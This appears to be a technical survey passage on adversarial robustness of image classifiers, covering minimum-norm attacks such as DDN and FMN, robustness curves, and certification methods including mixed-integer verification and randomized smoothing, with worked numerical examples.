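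The smallest value of ‖δ‖ is the robustness radius r*. This version of the problem is older than the fixed-radius one, as Liang, Liang and colleagues point out in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*. Both are still in use, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) divides attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm families.

Knowing r* solves the fixed-radius problem for every ball. It can also show that ε was badly chosen. Liang and colleagues estimated r* for 85 ImageNet photographs, using a distance meant to match human perception. Every estimate was far below 0.5, the distance at which earlier work had attacked the same network. A competent attack at 0.5 would therefore fool the network on all 85 images and would not show which were harder to attack.

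### The radius as a minimum over directions

Any non-zero perturbation is a direction u of size 1 multiplied by a distance t. Let t(u) be the distance at which the ray from x in direction u first meets an error, or infinity if it never does. If the classifier labels x correctly, then

r* = min over all u with ‖u‖ = 1 of t(u).

This holds because every error lies on some ray, and the nearest error of all must be the first one on its own ray. (The minimum exists if the scores are continuous, ties count as errors and there is at least one error.)

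For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, moving a distance t in direction u changes the score by t(w·u). The first crossing is therefore at t = 10/(−w·u) if w·u is negative; otherwise there is none. Lowering only the first entry gives a crossing distance of 3.33, and lowering only the second gives 2.5. The best direction, (−0.6, −0.8), gives 2, which is the L2 radius from the earlier formula.

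*Neural Expansion* (2026) calls t(u) a "generalization interval" and proves that no perturbation shorter than the smallest interval can change the label. The average interval is a poor substitute for the smallest one. In the paper's measurements of an MNIST network, the average over a set of directions rose from about 7 to 11.5 between the 1st and 50th epochs of training, but the intervals shrank in the directions to which the network was most sensitive, which are likely to determine r*.

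### Decoupling direction and norm

Minimum-norm attacks are harder to build than PGD. PGD limits the size of δ by projection, which has a simple formula, but no such formula gives the nearest misclassified image. The leading L2 attack before 2018, by Carlini and Wagner, avoided this problem by minimising ‖δ‖² + C·g, where g is how far the correct label's score exceeds the highest other score, or zero once the label is wrong. If C is too small, the label stays correct, and if it is too large, δ is longer than necessary. The best C for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, so the attack had to try several values for each image and run thousands of steps for each value.

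Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) removed C in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Their attack, DDN, uses the gradient only to choose a direction, and sets the length of δ by a separate rule. It starts with δ = 0 and a radius of 1, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, scale it to length α, and add it to δ.
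2. If the network mislabelled the image before this step, multiply the radius by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ so that its length equals the new radius, which puts it on a sphere around x.
4. Clip the pixels of x + δ to the valid range.

At the end, DDN returns the shortest perturbation that caused an error at any point in the run.

In this invented example, an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the classifier errs when the second pixel rises by at least 0.4, so r* = 0.4. The gradient always points in the direction (0, 1). Let α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, and suppose an earlier iteration has reached δ = (0.3, 0.4), which causes an error and has length 0.5.

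| Iteration | δ after the gradient step | New radius | δ after rescaling | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.300, 0.600) | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | (0.201, 0.402) | yes |
| 2 | (0.201, 0.602) | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | (0.128, 0.384) | no |
| 3 | (0.128, 0.584) | 0.405 × 1.1 = 0.4455 | (0.096, 0.435) | yes |

The useless change to the first pixel shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.1, while the radius falls too far, then rises again. The shortest perturbation so far that causes an error has length 0.4455. All the pixels stay in range, so clipping does nothing. If the second pixel had started at 0.58, the third iteration would have pushed it to 1.015. Clipping would then have reduced its change to 0.42 and left δ slightly inside the sphere, still causing an error.

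Once δ points along the gradient, its direction stops changing and the radius moves back and forth across the boundary. An increase and a decrease together multiply the radius by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ², so it drifts slowly downwards and the attack tries slightly different lengths each time. Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05 because 100 reductions of 5% take the radius from 1 to about 0.006, or roughly one and a half grey levels in a single pixel. This is close enough for rounding to give the smallest change an image file can store.

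DDN tries one point on each sphere and then moves to another radius, so it can find errors that no single large sphere contains. For this reason it does not test sphere-robustness, even though it projects onto spheres. It also needs a nonzero gradient to start, so it would have no direction to follow on the three-unit network h at x = 0, where the output is flat.

### Adapting a ball instead

In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) kept the changing radius but replaced the sphere with a ball. Their attack, FMN, shortens δ only when it is outside the current ball. They argue that forcing δ to full size at every step restricts the search under norms other than L2, especially those that favour changing few pixels. FMN works for L1, L2, L∞ and L0 (the number of changed entries), whereas DDN works only for L2.

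FMN also chooses its radius differently. Until it finds an error, it uses the linear classifier's formula to estimate how far away the boundary is:

new radius = ‖δ‖ + (lead of the correct label's score) / (dual norm of the lead's gradient).

If δ has size 0.3, the lead is 2 and the dual norm is 10, the next radius is 0.5. After the first misclassification, FMN shrinks or grows the radius by a percentage, as DDN does, but the percentage falls towards zero during the run to dampen oscillation. After a misclassification, the radius is never larger than the smallest successful perturbation found so far.

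### Results then and now

DDN's main gain was speed. The table compares DDN at 300 iterations with the full Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. Both attacks found an error for every image.

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, mean L2 size | Time | DDN, mean L2 size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 14 minutes | 1.436 | 4.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 30 minutes | 0.149 | 14 seconds |
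| ImageNet | 0.469 | 35 hours | 0.375 | 30 minutes |

These sizes are not the true radii. On ImageNet, the older DeepFool attack had a median size of 0.27, compared with 0.32 for DDN, although DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. DDN rounded its images to 256 grey levels, which may account for part of the difference.

DDN was fast enough to use in training. Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the closest misclassified inputs DDN found, with the perturbations shortened where necessary to an L2 length of 1. At a radius of 0.5, the network's accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 56.1% for a network from Mądry and colleagues. The comparison favours DDN, because Pintor and colleagues list the Mądry network as trained against L∞ attacks.

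FMN performed about as well as the best existing attacks under L2 and clearly better under L1. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 network, its median L1 perturbation size was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the next best attack. It usually came within 10% of its final result in fewer than 100 steps. It did worse than DDN on one MNIST network with a robustness guarantee, with a median L2 size of 0.94 compared with DDN's 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images caused the weaker result.

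By July 2026, neither DDN nor FMN was the best choice on its own. Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to divide a fixed number of network evaluations among a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks. The algorithm's L2 combinations include neither attack. FMN gets a small share of the evaluations under the other three norms, and a new minimum-norm version of PGD, which is part of the L1, L2 and L∞ combinations, uses FMN's rule for the radius.

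Scionis and colleagues compared their largest combination with AutoAttack at the standard radii, on 13 defences they hadn't used to choose it. Under L2 it was at least as strong on all 13. For one ImageNet defence, it cut measured robust accuracy at radius 3 from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L∞ it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, though the average difference was just 0.2 points. Attacks built for a fixed radius are therefore still slightly stronger at the L∞ radius most researchers use. The pool also relies entirely on gradients, so it can't properly test defences that hide them.

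### When a binary search finds the wrong crossing

Binary search looks like an easy way to find t(u) along one ray. It starts with a correctly classified point and a misclassified point further out, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half whose near end is classified correctly and whose far end is misclassified. FMN has an option to run ten steps of binary search on the line from x to an image from another class and start the attack from the result.

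Suppose a ray has errors at distances from 0.8 to 1.2 and beyond 3, so t(u) = 0.8. A search that starts from the error at distance 5 proceeds as follows.

| Test point | Label | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | correct | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | wrong | 2.5 to 3.75 |
| 3.125 | wrong | 2.5 to 3.125 |
| 2.8125 | correct | 2.8125 to 3.125 |

The search converges to 3, almost four times the true distance. Starting from a different error beyond 3 doesn't help, because repeated halving always reaches a point between 1.5 and 3, where the label is correct, and the search then discards everything closer to x. If the far end is at 2, the label there is correct, so the search has no error to start from and may report that the ray contains no errors. Only a far end between 0.8 and 1.2 leads to the right answer.

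Binary search assumes that every point past the first error on a ray is also misclassified, which is true when the correct region is star-shaped around x. The assumption fails for the collapsed networks from single-step training, where for many images a fifth of the FGSM step causes an error but the full step does not. A search back from the full step would miss those errors.

DDN can fail in the same way. Suppose its direction stays on this ray. If its first radius is 1, it starts among the nearer errors and shrinks the radius to about 0.8. If its first radius is 2, the label is correct, so it grows the radius past 3 and then stays near 3. Shrinking by 5% at a time can't get it across the gap to 1.2, because the radius grows again as soon as the label is correct. DDN can leave this region only if the gradient turns its direction towards another ray.

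Testing the ray outwards from x in small steps is safer than binary search. Steps of 0.1 would find the nearer errors after eight or nine tests, but could miss an error region less than 0.1 wide. Covering the ray out to 5 would take 50 tests, while binary search reaches the same precision in six.

Any perturbation that a minimum-norm attack returns causes an error, so its size is an upper bound on r*. A lower bound requires a certificate. The upper bound can be too high because the attack missed an earlier crossing on the ray or never tried the best ray. Liang and colleagues call the robustness radius more reliable than robust accuracy, since many perturbations can cause errors within a ball but all the smallest ones have the same size. That argument holds only for the exact radius, because an attack's estimate depends on the search, just as measured robust accuracy does.

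### Robustness curves and changes of ranking

With an estimate of r* for every test image, a researcher can draw a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy over the ball against its radius ε. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with r* greater than ε. If four images have radii of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the curve starts at 75%, because the network mislabels one image before any attack, and falls to 50% at 0.3, 25% at 0.5 and zero at 0.9. *AttackBench* (2024) lists the median radius, at which half of the attacks succeed, among the usual measures of minimum-norm attacks.

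Robust accuracy over balls can't rise with the radius. Here the measured curve can't rise either, even if the attack is poor, because every point comes from the same list of distances. Carlini and colleagues' check for attacks that succeed less often at larger radii therefore can't reveal a bad search. Comparing the results of several attacks image by image is a better test.

Two networks' curves can cross, and then their ranking depends on the radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured this for small CIFAR-10 networks under L∞. They used PGD for these curves, so the accuracies below are upper bounds. KW training minimizes a bound on the worst-case loss, and the two MMR methods push the decision boundary away from the training images.

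| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| KW | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two separate lists of radii, there can be data and two classifiers where one classifier does better at every radius on the first list and the other does better at every radius on the second. Of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported only one radius. Testing at one radius can favor training that moves the boundary just past that radius. Two of their curves, for networks trained at a radius of 0.1, changed slope at about 0.1, which may be a sign of this.

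The problem persists among the stronger defences of 2026. Scionis and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks with one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. At the standard L2 radius of 0.5, the first had 70.3% robust accuracy and the second had 58.9%, but the second overtook the first at larger radii. Under L∞, they saw only one pair of defences swap places beyond the standard radius, so the choice of radius seems to matter less there.

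Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an imaginary defence that does as well on each image as the best real one. The network trained on three norms scores slightly higher on this measure, 60.4% to 59.5%. Using the area avoids having to pick one radius, but it gives equal weight to every radius up to the largest in the comparison, including changes that may be too big to matter in practice. Scionis and colleagues accept that users should also consider where on the curve robustness matters most to them.

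They also suggest a way to save computing time. More searching can only lower a measured curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 network evaluations is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the researcher can stop and reject the new one. Its curve would still be lower if both defences were tested with 12,000 evaluations, but this doesn't prove that its true radii are smaller, because a better attack might lower the established defence's curve even further.

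Rankings can also change at a fixed radius if the attack becomes stronger. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "budget" to mean the amount of searching, not the size of δ. They attacked 42 pretrained image networks with PGD at an L2 radius of 0.25, first with 10 steps and then with 200. ViT-B/16 kept the correct label on 60.1% of images after 10 steps but on only 8.4% after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost 2 percentage points. Across the networks, the 10-step results had almost no rank correlation with the later loss (−0.006, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement).

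The same 10-step attack also gives a much more informative number, which the researchers call drift. Drift is how much further 10 steps of PGD lower the correct label's lead than a single full-size step does, divided by the drop that a linear approximation predicts. If the predicted drop is 10, the single step achieves 8 and PGD achieves 14, the drift is 0.6. The median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points, including all 11 with the highest drift but only five of the 11 with the best 10-step accuracy.

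Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested changes of radius separately, on 40 of the networks at five L2 radii from 0.1 to 0.4. For each pair of radii, they compared a network's drift at the smaller radius with the share of its surviving images that failed at the larger one. The rank correlation averaged 0.615, so drift also partly predicts failures in larger balls. Most of these networks had not been trained against attacks. Four robust networks that they tested at radius 0.25 lost no accuracy under attack between 10 and 200 steps, but that radius is small for such networks, since the standard L2 radius for ImageNet defences is 3.

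## Certificates: why proofs of robustness cover a ball

An error at distance 0.9 proves that the robustness radius r* is at most 0.9, but an attack cannot show how much smaller r* might be. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction. If the set is a ball, its radius is a certified radius, and for a correctly classified image it is a lower bound on r*. With an error at 0.9 and a certificate for the ball of radius 0.6, r* is between 0.6 and 0.9.

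The ball of radius 0.6 contains every smaller ball with the same center, so the certificate for 0.6 also holds at every smaller radius. A certificate for the sphere of radius 0.6 would cover only changes of exactly that size, so guaranteeing robustness to every change up to a given size requires a proof about a ball.

A wrong prediction can also have a certificate, so certified accuracy counts only the test images that the model labels correctly and that a verifier, a program that searches for certificates, certifies at radius ε. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack is never lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

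*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls a verifier complete if, given enough time, it always either finds an error or proves that there is none. Incomplete verifiers are faster but fail to certify some robust images. On small MNIST networks that were not trained with verification in mind, the best L∞ radius from an incomplete verifier was less than half the true one.

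### Exact verification with on/off variables

Tjeng and colleagues express the question of whether a ball contains an error as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exist.

The L∞ ball needs only two constraints per pixel, −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε, and the valid pixel range adds two more. The weighted sums inside the network are linear already, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z must be between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program adds a variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

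y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. Together, the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. A last constraint requires some wrong label to score higher than the correct one.

The three-unit network h from earlier, which errs when h(t) is greater than 0.5, shows how this works. With x = 0 and ε = 3, the input t runs from −3 to 3. The third unit's input, t − 3, is never positive, so that unit is always off and needs no variable. The other two units can each be on or off:

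| First unit | Second unit | Possible t | Largest h |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −3 to 1 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| on | on | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| off | on | none | – |

The solver finds the error at t = 2, which FGSM misses. At ε = 1.4, only the first unit is uncertain and h never exceeds 0.4, so the result is a certificate.

In the worst case, the number of on/off combinations doubles with every uncertain unit, so it is important to have few of them. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, only 1,906 of them were uncertain on average, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on just 0.31% of the test images. But this network's training had made it easy to verify, and it labelled only 27% of unperturbed images correctly. On MNIST, two networks with the same architecture but different training took 3.5 and 136 seconds per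 image.

The method also works for an L∞ sphere, because it can handle any set made of flat-sided pieces. This sphere is the surface of a cube with two faces per input value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. For h at radius 3, the faces are the two points −3 and 3, so the solver would certify the sphere despite the error at 2.

### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any base classifier, without analysing the network. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of many copies of the image, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier.

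Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label is the same for every δ with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

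In the proof for two labels, the base classifier that would lose the most votes when the image moves by δ is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its winning share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, this worst-case share is 90% at x, 61% at distance 0.5, and 50% at distance 0.64. The share depends only on the length of δ and falls as that length grows, so a guarantee at one radius also holds at every smaller radius.

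Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares can't certify anything beyond this ball. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier with the same shares at x would make the smoothed classifier change its label at x + δ. The ball therefore follows from the Gaussian noise, not from a convenient choice of threat model.

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the noise has a norm of about 27.7, roughly 43 times the certified radius. The base classifier's predictions at such distant points can still certify the area around x because smoothing averages over its errors. If the base classifier has a tiny enclosed error region close to x, almost no noisy copies land in it, so it hardly affects the vote.

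In practice, p_A must be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the radius certified from a sample of this size is at most about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. With the best σ for each radius, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3.

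### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Exact verification now has an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into parts when the bounds are too weak. It still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

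Ladner and colleagues also give results for image classifiers whose training makes them easier to certify. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column gives the range that must contain the true robust accuracy, from the share of images certified to the share either certified or undecided.

| Dataset and L∞ radius | Unperturbed | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
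|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |

These ranges are narrow, but the networks are weak. The PGD-trained network in the *FastAT Benchmark* reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, though no proof supports that figure.

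*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies L2 balls using networks whose scores provably can't change faster than a known rate. If the score of a two-label classifier changes by at most K per unit of distance, its certified radius at an input is |score|/K. LipNeXt networks with two billion parameters reached certified accuracies on ImageNet of 41.2% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at radius 1. Smoothing had reached 37% at radius 1 in 2019, but LipNeXt's guarantee has no sampling error and needs no noisy copies of the input.

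Smoothing has improved too. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models, a type of image generator, still lead on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long as its own method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation, which makes certification almost ten times faster.

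A bug in a verifier can produce a false certificate. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted errors that PGD does not find. Any verifier that certifies a ball containing one of these errors must have a bug, and the test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

Rounding can also undermine a proof, since most proofs assume exact arithmetic. When *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) accounted for rounding, the certified accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network at L2 radius 0.141 fell from 36.0% to at most 27.5%. The competition had a related problem because its earlier rules accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated set. One tool could prove a ball safe while another "refuted" the proof with a point just beyond it. Since 2026, the perturbed input must satisfy the original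 limits exactly.

### Why linear bounds give the same answer for a sphere

Verifiers that use linear bounds compute a linear function that is at most the correct label's lead over the other labels everywhere in the ball. If the function's minimum over the ball is positive, the classifier predicts the correct label throughout the ball. For example, if the function is 0.9 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ and the L2 radius is 0.1, the dual-norm formula gives a minimum of 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, at δ = (0.06, 0.08).

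A linear function that isn't constant keeps decreasing in one direction until it reaches the edge of the ball, so its minimum over the ball is also its minimum over the sphere. Restricting the attacker to the sphere therefore doesn't improve a bound based on this minimum, and the proof succeeds or fails for both sets together.

The same result follows from convexity. The sphere is not convex, because the midpoint between δ and −δ is the centre, which is not on the sphere. Its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, is the whole ball, since every point inside the ball lies on a line segment between two points of the sphere. A linear function's value at any point on a segment lies between its values at the endpoints, so its minimum over the ball equals its minimum over the sphere.

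*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses this fact to combine guarantees for different norms. If a linear classifier keeps its label on an L1 ball and an L∞ ball, it also keeps it on the convex hull of the two. For a CIFAR-10 image with an L1 radius of 1 and an L∞ radius of 0.01, the largest L2 ball inside the hull has radius 0.1, while the largest inside the union of the two balls has radius only about 0.02. Croce and Hein extend the larger guarantee to ReLU networks by training them to be linear over a wide region around each image.

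The equivalence between ball and sphere requires a linear bound that holds throughout the ball. For h at radius 3, the correct label's lead is 0.5 − h(t), which equals 0.5 at both −3 and 3. The constant 0.5 is therefore a valid lower bound on the sphere and proves robustness there, but the true lead at t = 2 is −0.5, so the bound does not hold throughout the ball. The equivalence can also fail once a verifier splits the ball into parts, because a linear bound on one part may reach its minimum on a cut through the interior, at a point that a verifier covering only the sphere could ignore.

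### Joining spheres into a ball

Proofs about several spheres can add up to a proof about a ball if the lead can't change too quickly between them. Suppose the correct label leads by at least μ everywhere on the sphere of radius r, and the lead changes by at most L per unit of distance. (L is a Lipschitz bound, like Hu and colleagues' K.)

Take any non-zero perturbation δ of size s. Scaling it to size r gives a point on the sphere, and the distance between the two is |r − s|. The lead at x + δ is therefore at least

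μ − L·|r − s|,

which is positive whenever |r − s| is less than μ/L. If r itself is less than μ/L, the argument also covers δ = 0, which is at distance r from every point on the sphere.

With μ = 0.5 and L = 2, each sphere covers all radii less than 0.25 away from its own:

| Radius of the sphere | Radii it covers |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 to 1.25 |

The ranges overlap, so the three spheres together certify every radius below 1.25, which covers the ball of radius 1. Two spheres would not be enough for radius 1, because each range excludes its endpoints.

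This argument can't accidentally certify an enclosed error region. The correct label's lead in h changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and it is 0.5 at distances 1 and 3 from x = 0. The spheres at those distances cover radii from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5, while the errors lie strictly between 1.5 and 2.5. No sphere with a radius in that gap has a positive lead everywhere, so no choice of spheres can fill it.

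Overestimating L makes the argument much weaker. The usual method multiplies the bounds for the separate layers, which for h gives √3 × √6 ≈ 4.24 instead of 1. Each sphere would then cover only 0.12 on either side. Hu and colleagues design their networks to keep this product close to the true value.

Treating the centre as a sphere of radius 0 gives Hu and colleagues' formula, which needs only a single evaluation of the network to find the lead. The same argument applies to randomized smoothing with two labels, because Φ⁻¹ of the winning probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, as Cohen and colleagues note. If σ = 0.5 and the smoothed classifier gives the correct label at least 90% of the votes everywhere on some sphere, it is also correct at every point whose distance from the centre is within 0.64 of that sphere's radius.

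Larger spheres are harder to use because a proof must cover every point on them, not just a sample. A complete verifier could do this under L∞, but it could usually check the whole ball instead, without needing a Lipschitz bound. Joining spheres makes most sense when proofs already exist at several fixed radii.

### What PGD misses

A complete verifier also shows how many errors an attack missed. Tjeng and colleagues compared theirs with PGD on four MNIST networks, each trained for the L∞ radius at which they tested it. For every image, the verifier determined whether an adversarial example existed within that radius. The last column covers only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

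| ε | Errors without attack | Errors with PGD | True errors | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD suggests a robust accuracy of 60.8%, but the true figure is 51.0%.

Tjeng and colleagues then grouped the vulnerable images by the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. PGD almost always succeeded when this size was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the size approached ε. They attribute this to there being few starting points that lead PGD to an error when the nearest error is only just inside the ball. They used one random start per image, so more starts would have found some of the errors that PGD missed.

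This is a problem for robustness claims that rest on attacks. Researchers usually train a network for a radius ε and report its accuracy at the same ε. If training pushes the nearest errors out to just under ε without removing them from the ball, the network will look more robust than it is. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could train for this deliberately. By planting errors, Zhou and colleagues showed that errors can be hidden from PGD, at least in small networks.

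Current attack suites are stronger than PGD with one start, so they probably miss fewer errors. How many they miss on large networks is unknown, because complete verifiers can't yet settle enough images there. Small differences between defences therefore call for caution, such as the half-point gap between PGD training and the best single-step methods under AutoAttack. In Tjeng and colleagues' tests, PGD's estimates were off by between 0.3 and 9.8 points.

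## Two uses of a fixed size: counting attacks and steering language models

The ball is usually the right set for security, but fixing the size lets researchers count how many perturbations of that size cause errors, or compare the effects of equally long vectors inside a language model.

### How many perturbations succeed

Robust accuracy depends on whether any harmful perturbation exists, not on how many there are. If a defence removed 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image, a perfect attack would still find one of the rest, and robust accuracy would be 0%, the same as with no defence. Olivier and Raj proposed adversarial sparsity to tell these cases apart, measuring how much of the allowed set an attacker must search, on average, to find an error.

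They keep only full-size perturbations (the L2 sphere or the L∞ corners), which simplifies the calculation and, they expect, loses little.

Under L2, sparsity is the average of an angle α over many random directions u. For each u, α is the smallest angle between u and any perturbation of length ε that causes an error.

1. Draw a random direction u. The smallest angle that works is somewhere between 0° and 180°.
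2. Run PGD with the midpoint of that range as a limit, pulling δ back whenever its angle to u exceeds the limit.
3. If PGD finds an error, keep the lower half of the range. Otherwise keep the upper half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about ten times, then average the results for 100 directions.

Binary search is valid for the angle, although it can fail along a ray from x. Every perturbation within 20° of u is also within 30° of it, so if there is an error within one angle, there is one within every larger angle. PGD can still miss an error, which moves the search to larger angles, so the measured sparsity tends to be too high.

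Under L∞, the search starts from a random corner and a random ordering of the image's 3,072 values. The attacker may change the corner's entries only at the first m positions in that order. Sparsity is the average smallest m that allows an error.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 0.5 for L2 and about 8/255 for L∞. Except in the first row, the L2 and L∞ figures come from separately trained networks. The sparsity figures cover only images that the attack can break.

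| Network | L2 robust accuracy | L2 sparsity | L∞ robust accuracy | L∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 10.3° | 0% | 57 |
| One-step PGD training | 62.1% | 32.0° | 40.1% | 229 |
| Ten-step PGD training | 67.3% | 31.7° | 47.2% | 277 |
| Larger network, newer method | 80.4% | 31.2° | 65.8% | 202 |
| The same with extra data | 82.3% | 33.3° | 62.9% | 213 |

Adversarial training roughly triples the angle and has an even larger effect under L∞. But among adversarially trained networks, those with higher L∞ robust accuracy often have lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images with few harmful perturbations, which leaves the more vulnerable images in the average.

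The measure is more informative about defences that a strong attack breaks on every image. Compressing images as JPEGs before classifying them left robust accuracy at 0%, but it raised L∞ sparsity from 57 to 81 and slightly lowered L2 sparsity. Olivier and Raj conclude that JPEG compression stops some L∞ perturbations, but that any apparent L2 robustness probably comes from misleading gradients. Ordinary training on images assembled from pieces of four others raised L∞ sparsity to 105 and the L2 angle to 15.6°, again without improving robust accuracy.

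Sparsity is not a direct count of attacks, though. For a linear classifier in many dimensions, it gives essentially the same information as r*, because a random u is almost at right angles to the most harmful direction, which makes α close to arcsin(r*/ε). At ε = 0.5, an angle of 10.3° corresponds to a robustness radius of 0.09, and 31.7° to one of 0.26.

Under L∞, if the harmful corners are scattered at random, a sparsity of m means that roughly one corner in 2^m causes an error. That would be about one in 10^17 for the undefended network and one in 10^83 after ten-step PGD training. But harmful corners may cluster. Olivier and Raj give the example of a classifier that errs at every corner where one pixel value rises. Half of all corners cause errors, yet the average m is about 768, because half the searches succeed at once and the others succeed only when they reach that value. By this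 measure, the classifier would look more robust than any network in the table.

### When the errors lie inside the sphere

Considering only full-size perturbations can miss errors closer to x, as it does for the earlier classifier whose only errors fill a disc of radius 0.2, centred at distance 1 from x. At ε = 1, the sparsity is 79°. At ε = 1.2, the circle of radius ε around x touches the disc at a single point, and sparsity rises to 90°. At ε = 2, the circle contains no errors, so the image counts as robust despite the errors inside the circle.

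In practice, a search of the corners alone could miss some errors in networks that collapse during single-step training. PGD breaks these networks with perturbations that change many pixels by much less than the limit, although some of their errors may also lie near corners.

Olivier and Raj may have seen a milder version of this in a network they trained at an L2 radius of 0.5. Sparsity mostly fell as they increased the attack radius, but it peaked locally at 0.5. They suggest that, for some images, training had removed harmful perturbations from the sphere but not from its interior. If so, their assumption that little is lost would be least reliable at the radius researchers test most often.

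Their search makes this explanation less certain. The measure is defined only on the sphere, but the L2 version of PGD they used allows any δ of size at most ε, so it could have found some of the errors inside the sphere.

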